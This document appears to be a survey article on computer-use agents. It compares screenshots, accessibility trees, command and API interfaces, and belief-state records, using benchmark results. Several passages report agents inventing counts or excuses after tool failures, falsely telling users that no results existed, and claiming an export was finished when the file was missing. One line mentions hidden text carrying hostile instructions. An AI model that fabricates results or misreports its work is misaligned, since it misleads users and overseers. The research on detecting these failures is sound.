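In one example, a privacy pop-up covered the flight form on an airline's website. From a screenshot, the agent recognized the pop-up but clicked in the wrong place. With the full tree, it tried to fill in the form, because the tree listed the form and the pop-up together. With the shortened version, it dealt with the pop-up and continued.

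Leading models now score far higher on OSWorld, so these gains may not carry over to them. Takeshita and colleagues also based their rules on 145 screens from the kinds of application that OSWorld uses, so the rules may work less well on other kinds.

### Missing, outdated and slow trees

The most serious objection is that accessibility trees depend on developers to label their software. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens that researchers use to build computer-use agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements counted as needing a description had none, and for input controls the figure was 73%. Both figures are upper limits, because the count includes some decorative images that need no description, and an element without its own description may still get a name from a nearby label or the text inside it.

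Some content has no entry in the tree. If a program draws its own charts or controls on a canvas, the tree may not include them, and items in a long list may be missing until they scroll into view. In *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of business software, agents did better overall with trees alone than with screenshots, and best with both, but trees were a poor fit for older applications.

Supporters reply that an agent can use vision for whatever the tree lacks, as Tactile does. Liu and colleagues add that better labels would help both agents and people who use screen readers. That gives developers another reason to write labels, but it doesn't help agents use software that is unlabeled today.

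Trees also go out of date. If a list refreshes after the agent has read it, an old identifier may refer to nothing, or a different control may have the same name. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' software finds each target again just before acting. If the original element has gone, it rejects the action rather than substituting a similar element. This check relies on the program's accessibility data, so it can't catch errors in that data.

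Slowness used to be a stronger objection. *PC Agent* (2024) avoided full trees when recording people at work because collecting one took tens of seconds to minutes. In a recorded Zoom session, Tactile read trees of up to 468 elements in 0.24 to 0.85 seconds. That is only one application, but it shows that reading a tree doesn't have to be slow.

Finally, benchmarks can make trees look better than they are in practice. Bedi and colleagues found that trees generally beat screenshots on hospital paperwork, but their trees included stable identifiers that developers add for automated testing. They acknowledge that real hospital and insurance systems typically don't expose these. Guan and colleagues removed such testing identifiers from every page in ComponentBench, and five of the six models still did better with a tree than with plain screenshots. However, most of those pages used three popular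 component libraries, which may have better accessibility data than old hospital software.

### When the user and the agent see different things

An agent reading a tree and a person watching the screen can get different information from the same page. Takeshita and colleagues note that trees can include elements that are not visible. For example, a shop might leave last week's price in a hidden panel, and the agent could report that price while the user sees only the current one. The user would have trouble finding the cause without a record of the text the agent received. Hidden text can also contain hostile instructions.

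The tree can also lack things the user sees. Takeshita and colleagues' method has no access to colors or icon shapes, so an agent using it might be unable to follow a request to "open the file with the red icon". In one of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' recorded tasks, a value the agent had entered was missing from the tree's feedback. The agent took a screenshot, confirmed the value was there, and continued using the tree.

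## The case for commands and APIs

Screenshots and accessibility trees describe an interface that developers built for people. An agent can often skip that interface and work directly with a program's files or functions. To check whether a spreadsheet cell contains a formula, for example, it can run a short script that reads the cell from the saved file.

Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) argue in *CLI-Anything* that agents should use commands or APIs whenever a program allows it and keep the screen as a fallback. Text also suits language models. Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Terminal Agents* that a terminal returns output, error messages and exit codes (numbers that signal success or failure) as text, while an agent using a graphical interface has to infer much of the program's state from the layout.

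### A tool call from schema to result

A tool call depends on a schema, a structured description of what the tool does and which arguments it takes. The harness puts the schema in the model's prompt. This simplified one is modeled on a commercial people-search service that Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested in *SilentProbe*:

```
{
  "name": "search_people",
  "description": "Find people by job level and company size",
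  "parameters": {
    "seniority": {"type": "string"},
    "employees_range": {"type": "string"}
  }
}
```

The model has only this description to go on, not the code behind the tool. If a user wants to know how many vice presidents work at companies with 51 to 200 employees, a correct call would be:

```
{
  "name": "search_people",
  "arguments": {"seniority": "vp", "employees_range": "51,200"}
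}
```

Software between the model and the service can check the arguments against the schema. Both arguments are strings, so the call passes. The value `vice_president` would also pass, even though this service doesn't recognize it. If the schema listed the allowed values in an enum, the software could reject any other value and return the list.

The service then runs the search and returns structured text with the status code 200, the web's code for a successful request. The harness adds this text to the prompt.

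The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering tools to models. A developer writes a server that provides the tools, and any compatible application, such as Claude Code or the VS Code editor, can connect to it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), MCP's software kits recently passed 400 million downloads a month, four times the figure at the start of the year.

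Under the Model Context Protocol, the application sends a `tools/list` request to get the schemas and a `tools/call` request to use a tool. In an example from the protocol's specification (2025), the call names `get_weather` and gives New York as the location. The reply contains a short weather report and an `isError` field set to false. The protocol's documentation for the Go programming language recommends that a tool put its own errors in the result, with `isError` set to true. The harness can then pass the error to the model like any other result, but only if the tool detects the failure.

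The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) lets a server limit its list of tools to those the user's permissions allow, so the tools on offer can differ between users. The list can also arrive in pages, and if an application reads only the first page, the model won't receive the rest. The same version removed the protocol's session identifier, as Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless Updates* explains. Each request now stands alone, so a tool that needs to keep track of an open project has to store that information elsewhere.

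### Commands designed for a model

Commands designed for people can still be a poor fit for a model. SWE-agent (2024), an early system for fixing bugs in code repositories, gave a language model its own commands for searching, editing and running code, and feedback that was easier for it to use. The same model got better results with this interface. Yang, Fan and Huang cite SWE-agent as evidence that interface design affects how well an agent performs.

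CLI-Anything extends the idea to programs that people normally operate with a mouse. Its interface to the 3D graphics program Blender has 53 public commands, for tasks such as adding an object or moving a light. These commands edit a description of the scene in JSON, a structured text format. To produce an image, the interface converts the description into a Python script, runs Blender itself without its window and checks that an output file exists.

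The main argument is that commands give the agent more direct feedback. After a click, the agent has to infer from a screenshot whether the change succeeded. With CLI-Anything, it can run a command that returns the project's current state or lists the changes so far.

A person returning to a window can see which project is open and where they left off. CLI-Anything keeps this information in files:

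- A session file records the current project and whether it has unsaved changes.
- Before a change, the software saves a copy of the project in an undo history, so the agent can go back after a failed attempt.
- While one process writes to the session file, a lock keeps others from writing to it and corrupting it. This works only on platforms that support such locks.

An ordinary shell also keeps state between commands, such as the current directory, but it may not show that state in its output.

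The JSON description can be correct even if the exported image is wrong. Yang, Fan and Huang therefore require tests on the finished file, such as checks of an image's pixels or a video's duration.

Blender was a convenient case because it already has a Python interface. The card game *Slay the Spire II* had no suitable interface, so CLI-Anything adds a small program inside the running game that reads the player's cards and the enemies' intentions and offers the agent 24 actions, such as playing a card. Yang, Fan and Huang accept that an agent may still need the screen when a program's state is inaccessible or when only the picture can show whether a change worked. CLI-Anything shows that developers can build these interfaces. It leaves benchmark tasks to future work, so it does not show whether agents perform better with them.

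### StateAct

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested that claim with *StateAct*, a harness whose main agent works through code. (An earlier, unrelated system of the same name has the agent summarize its state in words.)

The researchers first point out that different states can produce the same screenshot. A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may contain that number or the formula `=SUM(B2:B6)`, and only the formula will update when the cells above it change. An agent that reads the cell from the file can see which it is in one step. An agent using the screen can also find out by selecting the cell, but this takes extra steps. The researchers also argue that small misreadings add up over hundreds of steps.

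StateAct's main agent has a shell, Python and a file editor, but no mouse. It can delegate work to one helper that operates the screen and another that reads and controls webpages through their structure. When the main agent declares the task finished, a separate checker receives the original request and access to the machine, but not the main agent's account of its work. If the checker finds a problem, the main agent tries again, for up to three rounds. In one calendar task, the checker found that only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar, although a downloaded copy was complete.

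The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 long tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

| Setup | Tasks fully completed (%) | Average score with partial credit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard screenshot harness | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| StateAct | 26.9 | 61.6 |
| StateAct without the final checker | 23.1 | 57.5 |
| StateAct without its plan and history summaries | 21.3 | 58.7 |
| StateAct with the main agent using the screen itself | 18.5 | 51.3 |
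| Shell only | 15.7 | 45.9 |

StateAct completed about seven more tasks than the screenshot harness and cost about $7.80 per task, compared with $72. Giving the main agent control of the screen lowered the score more than removing either of the other parts, which supports working through code. The advantage seems to depend on long tasks, because on the shorter ones in OSWorld-Verified, StateAct completed 78.4% and the standard harness 77.3%.

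The agent with only a shell did worse than the one with screenshots, but it also lacked the helpers and the final checker, so this result doesn't show how much the missing screen mattered. In a more informative comparison, the researchers kept the same main agent but gave the screen helper a much weaker model, and the average score fell from 61.6% to 43.2%. The main agent had called this helper in only 28 of the 108 tasks, but those tasks evidently included work that code couldn't easily do.

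Access to the saved state also didn't show whether the answer was right. The final checker passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It could find a missing file or an unsaved change, but when it worked out a value from the same source as the main agent, it often made the same mistake.

### What an API response hides

An API response can be as incomplete as a screenshot, and its tidy format gives little warning.

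Services often return long lists in pages, and *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* warns that an agent can mistake partial output for complete evidence. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports that 6 of 14 public research APIs, when asked for more records per page than their limit allowed, returned a shorter page than requested without an error. Some lookups return only the first match. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) points out that such a result looks the same whether one record matches or two, so an agent could change the wrong record.

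A service or wrapper can also cut off a long field before the part the agent needs. A cache, which stores earlier answers to save time, can return a correctly formatted but outdated value.

The service may also ignore part of the request. When Li and colleagues wrote the company size as `51-200`, with a hyphen instead of a comma, the people search returned 160,884 results. A search with no size limit returned the same number, which strongly suggests that the service had discarded the condition. An agent that trusted this result would report people at companies of every size.

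*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes labeling each piece of evidence as a value, a successful search with no match, a failed search or outdated information. If a hospital's database times out, for example, the agent shouldn't conclude that the hospital has no free beds. A successful search with no match is good evidence of absence only if the database covers what the agent is looking for.

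### Two readings of an empty list

Suppose an agent searches for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees and enters the job level as `vice_president`. The service returns status 200 and an empty list, which could mean that there are no such people or that the service uses a different term for them. Here the term is the problem, because the same search with `vp` returns 28,417 people.

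The empty list alone doesn't show the agent which conclusion is correct, so Li and colleagues suggest repeating the search without the filter. If that returns many people, it's unlikely, though still possible, that none of them are vice presidents. An enum in the schema would prevent the problem by giving the model the accepted terms before it searches.

Li and colleagues tested this with twelve models and a parameter for a person's department. The parameter's description gave only one example, "executive", out of at least eighteen accepted terms. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term the service didn't recognize. After the researchers added an enum, this happened in none of 89 attempts.

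In 41% of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the model wrongly told the user that no matching people existed, and in 12% it invented a number. In 11 runs the model tried another term, but it never recovered the missing results. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the APIs, although adding an enum doesn't require that platform.

An agent can also get an empty result because it searched on a false assumption. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) asked an agent to scrap circuit boards with water damage. The boards were in the warehouse, but the agent assumed they were in a fridge, searched for a storage location that didn't exist and concluded from the empty result that someone had already discarded them.

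### Experiments on tools that fail without an error

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes a November 2026 experiment that measured what agents do with plausible but wrong results. Agents had to count how many of 400 catalog records matched two or three conditions. The researchers added faults to the server, such as ignoring one of the conditions, while it still returned status 200. It returned only counts and repeated the same error each time, so agents couldn't catch the error by inspecting the records or trying again.

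Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and stronger model, did so in 89.4%. The researchers introduced the faults deliberately, so these figures don't show how often tools fail in normal use.

A harness can detect some of these faults without knowing the right answer. For any two conditions A and B, correct counts N must satisfy:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

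Suppose a catalog has 120 liver samples, 50 of them human. Queries for human and non-human liver samples should return 50 and 70, which add up to 120. If the server ignores the species condition, both queries return 120, and the sum of 240 reveals the fault.

With only this warning, the open models got 70.1% of answers wrong. When the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count could not be determined, this fell to 18.2%, ranging from 0% to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the suspect number, only 1.7% of answers were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol responded better to warnings. It got 11.3% of answers wrong after a warning alone and none wrong when the harness withheld the number.

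The harness prevented wrong answers mostly by giving no answer, and the share of correct answers in faulty runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some faults also satisfy the equation, so the check can miss them. On six new kinds of fault, 24.5% of the results were still wrong with the check, compared with 61.1% without it.

A clear error was more useful because the agent could recover from it. In a test on nine real APIs, the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation. The open models were right 70.8% of the time when the harness rejected names missing from the API's published list, but only 3.5% of the time without that check.

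*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared both kinds of failure on the same set of tasks. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. An instruction to check every result made no clear difference for the two models tested with it.

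A more specific instruction worked in a different setting. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on tool results that lacked a usable value. The model never invented a value or a false excuse when the result was marked as an error, but did so in up to 45.3% of cases when the status was "ok". Requiring it to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. Many of these tool results were visibly unusable, such as a value replaced by "[REDACTED]". The wrong values in Kraishan's study looked normal, so the model needed other information to recognize them.

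Error flags can't catch every failure either. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool can't detect when it has failed to find what the agent needs, so something else has to judge whether the results contain an answer.

### When the right tool doesn't exist

An agent with a fixed set of tools can do only what those tools allow. If a banking agent's tools can only read a balance and transfer money, the agent can't freeze a card, even if the bank's website has a button for it that an agent using the screen could click.

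Supporters of commands reply that an agent with a shell can write the missing tool itself. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in Odoo, a program companies use to manage sales, stock and staff. They gave the agent a shell, a database login and short examples of five kinds of record, but no full documentation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest supplier. Its scores fell as the tasks involved more decisions and constraints. Current models are much stronger, but even this older one could work in complex business software without tools designed for each task.

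The reply applies only when a script has something to connect to, and here the researchers had supplied the database login. A closed program may offer no such access, or may need a new interface built into it, as *Slay the Spire II* did.

Custom code can also lack the safeguards of a purpose-built tool. A bank's transfer function can refuse a prohibited payment, but an agent that writes its own script may have to implement the rule itself. In one of the Odoo tasks, the agent was allowed to order only from American suppliers. Its script selected suppliers with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database had a field for the country, and nothing in the software flagged the mistake.

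## The case for an explicit record of beliefs

Screenshots, accessibility trees and commands give an agent different information, but some researchers think the greater weakness is what the agent retains afterwards, which is usually just the transcript.

Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that longer context windows, step-by-step reasoning and reflection all accumulate text without tracking how likely each possibility is. Two transcripts can support the same belief and still lead a model to different actions. An agent that finds the drawer empty and then the shelf has the same information as one that checked them in the opposite order, but the two prompts differ, so the model may respond differently.

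The proposed remedy is an explicit record of what the agent currently believes. Researchers have built records ranging from plain written summaries to probabilities that a separate program calculates.

### A written belief in place of the history

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the transcript with a short written belief. On each turn, the harness calls the model twice. In the first call, the model receives the task instructions, the previous belief, the last action and its result, and writes a new belief. In the second, it receives only the task instructions and the new belief, and chooses an action.

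One example comes from Wordle, in which a player has six guesses to find a five-letter word. The secret word was GUARD. The agent believed that the word had no C, O, N or Y, and that it had an R somewhere other than second place. It guessed STARE and learned that S, T and E were absent and that A and R were in the right places. The agent then updated its belief, adding S, T and E to the excluded letters and placing A third and R fourth. After that, it could discard the guess and the feedback.

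The researchers tested three models on 40 tasks in each of five settings: Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, two question-and-answer guessing games and a simulated customer service desk. By the twentieth step, the beliefs averaged between 21% and 52% of the length of the full history, depending on the model. But agents using the beliefs often did worse than agents with the full history. Success fell by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

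The main danger is that a mistake in the belief carries over to later turns. In one game of Mastermind, the secret code was 4518. DeepSeek R1's belief correctly allowed twelve codes, all starting with 45. It guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and that the fourth was not in the code. Of the twelve, only 4518, 4527 and 4537 fit this result. But the model's reasoning relied on feedback from an earlier guess that it had never made, and its new belief left out 4518. The model no longer had the transcript that could have exposed the mistake. Later feedback can contradict a false belief and lead the model to correct it, but by then it has wasted turns.

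Lidayan and colleagues trained the model to write better beliefs. They tested this on a task in which the model guesses a lock's three-character code and gets feedback like Wordle's. A program worked out which characters were still possible in each position, and the model earned a reward only if its belief matched the program's result exactly. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 9.7 wrong guesses with the full history and 10.8 with a belief. Rewarding accurate beliefs reduced the 10.8 to 9.0. Peak token use was about 800, compared with 2,050 for the full history.

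A program can compute the correct belief for a lock, but not for most real tasks. For a programming task in which the agent questions a simulated user, the researchers instead rewarded beliefs that let the model reconstruct the user's latest reply. This reward raised the share of tasks on which the agent passed every test from 31.4% to 35.6%, still below the 39.3% it achieved with the full history. On a search task with 16 questions, agents with beliefs did nearly as well without any such reward as agents with the full history, answering 3.45 questions correctly on average compared with 3.63, and used about a thirteenth of the memory.

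### Progress and selected observations

In *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps part of the history in a record that contains the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried in that stage, the actions now available and a few saved observations. After each action, the model decides whether to save the latest observation, states which stage it has reached and chooses the next action. If the stage hasn't changed, the harness adds the last action to the list of attempts.

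Suppose an agent has to heat some milk and is still looking for it. The record lists the cupboards the agent has tried, so the agent can avoid searching them again. But Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that the record is not a probability estimate, so it doesn't show where the milk is likely to be.

PABU completed 81.0% of tasks across eight text environments in the AgentGym collection, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model trained on the same recorded runs. However, PABU also changed how the model learned from those runs, and a separate experiment measured the effect of that change.

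In this experiment, a small model worked on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. With the full history and ordinary training, it completed 48.5% of the tasks. Dropping unhelpful actions from the training data raised this to 80.5%, and replacing them with useful ones raised it to 84.5%. Switching from the full history to PABU's record then raised it to 90.0%. Better training data accounted for 36 of the 41.5 points gained, and the record for 5.5. The record also halved the text the model had to read.

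### What a single best guess loses

Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) object in *Agent-BRACE* that written summaries such as ABBEL's and PABU's reduce the agent's belief to a single most likely state. This overstates the problem with ABBEL, whose belief in a game of Mastermind listed several possible codes, but such a list still doesn't show how likely each code is.

A standard puzzle shows why this matters. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. Suppose the tiger is behind the right-hand door, but the first sound seems to come from the left.

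A summary that keeps only the best guess would now read "the tiger is behind the left door". An agent that trusts it would open the right door, where the tiger actually is, and lose 100 points. The summary left out the 15% chance that the tiger was there.

An agent that keeps track of the probabilities can calculate that opening the right door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. Listening again loses only 1 point. If the next sound comes from the right, it cancels out the first, and the chances return to 50:50. After two more sounds from the right, the probability that the tiger is behind the right door is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%. Opening the left door is now worth about 6.7 points on average, so the agent opens it and is safe.

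### A verbal probability for each claim

Agent-BRACE uses one model to write the belief and another to act on it. The belief is a list of separate claims, such as where an exit leads or what the agent is carrying. Each claim has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown.

After each action, the first model receives the goal, the previous belief and the new observation. It marks a claim as "confirmed" if the agent has just observed that it is true, and replaces any claim that the observation contradicts. In one cooking game, the agent opened a door and its claim about the south exit went from "possible" to "confirmed", while the location of the cookbook remained "unknown". The second model then uses the goal, the updated belief and the new observation to choose an action.

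Singh and colleagues tested the design on three kinds of text game (quests, treasure hunts and cooking) but trained the agents only on quests. The table gives the average percentage of games won with two small Qwen models.

| Agent | 3-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Full history, trained to act | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Agent-BRACE with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
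| Agent-BRACE without joint training of the belief writer | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Plain summary from an untrained summarizer | 39.4 | 45.3 |

Singh and colleagues emphasize the large gap between Agent-BRACE and the plain summary, but the summarizer was also untrained. The last two rows isolate the effect of the labels better, because neither belief writer was trained with the acting model. There, the labeled claims score 11 to 12 points higher. Joint training made a bigger difference of 21 to 23 points.

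The larger model won more cooking games with the full history (75.5%) than with Agent-BRACE (69.0%). On ALFWorld, Agent-BRACE was slightly ahead, at 30.7% to 27.9% for the full history.

The labels were poor probability estimates. The researchers converted them to numbers and calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over a game, so the labels remained less accurate than always answering 50%.

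Part of the problem is that the conversion treated "unknown" as a probability of zero. "Unknown" was supposed to mean that the agent had no evidence, and 68% of claims with that label early in a game were true. Labels at the other end of the scale were much more reliable, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims true.

### Several hypotheses at once

Recording claims separately can also leave out how facts depend on each other. Suppose a mug is in either the cabinet or the sink, with equal probability. If a record gives each location a 50% chance and treats the two as independent, it implies a 25% chance that the mug is in both places and a 25% chance that it is in neither. A record with two complete hypotheses, one for each location, rules out both impossible cases.

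*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its record from such hypotheses but stores them as vectors (lists of numbers) instead of text, because repeatedly rewriting text can drop evidence or alternatives. The vectors go straight into the model alongside its ordinary input. One part of the record holds the evidence that all the hypotheses share, and eight others hold the competing hypotheses, each with a weight. The whole record takes up the space of 12 tokens, however long the run.

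The update starts with each hypothesis assigning a probability to each possible outcome of the agent's action. If the agent opens a drawer and finds it empty, a hypothesis that placed the laptop in that drawer will have given that outcome a low probability. To score each hypothesis, the software takes the logarithm of the probability that hypothesis gave the actual outcome and subtracts the average over all eight. It uses these scores to revise the hypotheses, then recalculates their weights.

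The table compares LAMB with other agents in ALFWorld, the science experiments of ScienceWorld, the grid puzzles of BabyAI and the survival game Crafter. The first two columns show the percentage of tasks completed, and the others show average progress.

| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMB, on Qwen3-8B | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |
| PABU | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 32.3 |
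| Qwen3-8B with full history, trained on the tasks | 62.5 | 40.5 | 81.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with full history, no task training | 97.5 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 50.9 |

LAMB completed 92.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 62.5% for the same base model with the full history, but the belief accounts for less than half of this gain. When Ding and colleagues retrained LAMB without giving the belief to the acting model, it still completed 80.0%. LAMB's training also used facts from the simulator that the agent couldn't observe. Removing only the competing hypotheses reduced LAMB's score to 86.0%, so they seem to help. Gemini 3 Flash did better than LAMB on ALFWorld with only a transcript, which suggests that a strong model may not need a separate record for tasks of this length.

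Ding and colleagues also tested what each kind of memory retained by checking whether an observation could still be picked out from four candidates eight steps later. This worked every time with the full history and with LAMB, but only 33% of the time with PABU, compared with 25% for guessing. Since a transcript keeps the evidence, the argument for a belief record depends on whether models use that evidence well.

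About 20% of PABU's actions on ALFWorld repeated a failed attempt without fixing the cause, while LAMB never did this. The researchers attribute these repeats to the written record, which often includes what the agent tried but not whether it failed or why.

### A filter outside the model

In Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine, a separate program applies the belief update formula to each action and observation instead of the language model. The program then gives the model a list of possible states with their probabilities. The model chooses the next action based on this list and never receives the history.

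The researchers prove that such an agent's choices depend on the history only through the belief, so two histories that support the same belief can't lead to systematically different actions. The model can still make a bad decision from correct probabilities.

They tested the engine on the tiger puzzle with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With the engine, the agent usually listened again before opening a door and chose correctly in 38 of 40 games. An agent that wrote its own belief in words always opened a door after the first sound and chose correctly in 32 games, as did an agent with no belief.

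A second set of 25 games weakens this result, because the same engine succeeded only 84% of the time, close to the other agents' 80%. The second test was a simulated network attack in which each of six machines could be vulnerable or secure. The agent with a written belief had the highest average score, but the margins of error overlapped too much to tell the methods apart. The researchers also planned a comparison with an agent that keeps the full history, but their budget didn't cover it, so their experiments didn't test their central claim about accumulated text.

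The engine also needs a POMDP with every state and probability specified, which is practical only for small problems. Six machines with two conditions each give 2⁶ = 64 states, but thirty machines would give more than a billion.

Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest approximations such as particle filters, which track a sample of possible states instead of all of them. This makes the calculation manageable, but someone still has to supply a model of how the environment behaves. If an observation is impossible under the model, the engine flags it for a person to review.

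The other designs avoid this problem by giving up exact probabilities. Jiang and colleagues track progress because an agent can describe its stage in a task without knowing the full state of the environment. Singh and colleagues let the model write claims in ordinary language, but they specify which topics the claims must cover, such as exits and inventory. They leave finding those topics automatically to future work. Without this guidance on topics and the initial training on example beliefs, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 79.3% to 69.3%, below the 74.0% of the agent with the full history.

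### Whether the record controls the action

An accurate record is useful only if the agent acts on it. Lidayan and colleagues found that when DeepSeek R1 had both a written belief and the full transcript, it sometimes ignored the belief and worked everything out again from the transcript. ABBEL and the Belief-State Engine prevent this by withholding the transcript, but the model could still act on habit or on irrelevant details in the prompt.

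Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, offers a way to check whether a model uses the information that should determine its action. Each test question had six permitted actions, such as choosing option A, deferring or vetoing, and one piece of information in the prompt determined the correct one. If the model uses that information, changing it should change the action, while changing an irrelevant detail should not.

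Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time when its prompt included the decisive information. When Jia removed only that information, accuracy fell to 3.7%. In another test, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max chose correctly every time when given only the decisive information.

These results show that a stated belief can control what a model does, but the conditions were easy. In the last test, the decisive information made the correct action nearly explicit, whereas an agent on a long task has to draw conclusions from a belief it wrote itself. Jia also makes no claim about the reasoning inside the model.

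The measure had some value on more realistic work. Six models had to find which file needed changing to fix each of 300 reported software bugs. Jia first predicted their successes from factors such as the model's confidence and the consistency of its answers, then added a score for how closely the answers depended on the decisive information. Adding the score raised the chance that the predictions ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure from 87.3% to 93.5%.

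A model that follows its record closely will also follow a wrong one. When Jia replaced the decisive information with information from a different question, GPT-5.4 mini acted on it in 95.8% of cases and Qwen3-Max in 53.3%. A simple check in the harness, which deferred whenever the information belonged to another question, reduced both rates to 3.3%. That check wouldn't have helped in the Mastermind game, where the belief was about the right code but was wrong in ruling it out.

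## Screen and command line compared on the same tasks

Benchmarks usually test screen agents and command-line agents on different tasks with different checks, so you can't tell from their scores whether the interface limits what an agent can do. Testing that requires giving both kinds of agent the same tasks.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for comparing screen and command-line agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, including the audio editor Audacity and the 3D design program FreeCAD. Both kinds of agent received the same instructions and starting files. Software then checked the final state, and a task counted as complete only if every check passed.

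### The rules for each side

The researchers started from *OpenComputer* (2026), a collection of desktop tasks whose instructions often listed the menu steps to follow. They rewrote these instructions to describe only the intended result. They also dropped tasks that depended on one interface and added others to restore the balance.

The screen agents received screenshots and could click, drag, scroll, type and use keyboard shortcuts. They were not allowed to open a terminal or a program's scripting console, even with the mouse.

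The command agents could change things only through "skills", the application commands that CLI-Anything by Yang and colleagues provides. They could use the shell only to find and run these skills and to read files. The prompt prohibited editing a document with a Python script or rewriting a settings file, which a coding agent would normally do. If no skill could do the job, they had to declare the task infeasible. The benchmark therefore compares screen use with a fixed set of commands, and does not test what an agent could do with unrestricted use of code.

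### The screen's lead and where it reverses

The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%, although it had the newer model. All three models tested with both interfaces did far better with the screen.

| Model | Screen (%) | Original skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9 | 24.3 |
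| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1 | 25.2 |

Codex with GPT-5.5 took about three minutes per task on the command line, compared with seven and a half for GPT-5.4 on the screen. Codex's results also varied much more between kinds of work. It completed every task in Godot, a game development program, but only 9.8% of those in RenderDoc, a graphics debugging tool.

Two tasks show what each interface makes easy. In the first, agents had to draw a four-page diagram in draw.io with named pages, labeled shapes and connecting lines. Every command agent completed it, because the skills could add each page, shape and connection directly. Every screen agent failed, and the runs the researchers describe reached the step limit with only part of the diagram drawn.

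The second task is to add four chapter labels to an Audacity project. Every screen agent did this through Audacity's own controls, but the command agents all failed because the skills didn't reliably write the labels into the saved project.

### Repairing the skills

Zhou and colleagues suspected that missing skills explained much of the gap. They compared the skills' code with each check and found the original skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. They then had Codex add and repair skills until tests showed the skills could satisfy every check.

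With the repaired skills, GPT-5.5 completed 69.3% of the tasks, ten percentage points more than the best screen agent. The table shows how the repair affected different kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Screen, GPT-5.4 (%) | Original skills, GPT-5.5 (%) | Repaired skills, GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and references | 42.9 | 22.4 | 81.6 |
| Audio | 73.5 | 42.9 | 81.6 |
| 3D design | 46.9 | 67.3 | 73.5 |
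| Spreadsheets | 61.1 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| Web | 88.2 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| All tasks | 59.1 | 48.2 | 69.3 |

Zhou and colleagues call the 69.3% a diagnostic upper bound, because the repair relied on knowing exactly what the checks tested. A developer writing skills for real users wouldn't have that information, and the repaired skills might lack what a new task requires.

The agent still failed 135 of the 440 tasks. Tests of the repaired skills showed that a skill existed for each check, but the agent also had to choose and combine the right skills. The drop in spreadsheets was only two tasks, so it may be chance. The web result is less likely to be chance, since the command agent scored 53 points below the screen agent after the repair.

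### Two kinds of failure

The researchers also examined 80 failed runs from before the repair by the best agent on each side, and assigned one main cause to each run. They attributed 93.8% of the command-side failures to missing or faulty skills. In one FreeCAD task, the agent had to change the labels of four objects. The skill tried to read FreeCAD's file as if it were in the skill's own JSON format and crashed, and the agent declared the task infeasible.

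When agents used the screen, 61.3% of the failures were mistakes in carrying out a sequence of steps, such as doing them in the wrong order or skipping a required confirmation. The other 38.7% came from failing to find the right control. One agent correctly created three labels in Audacity and then had to export them to a text file. It used an export dialog and reported that it had finished, but the file didn't exist.

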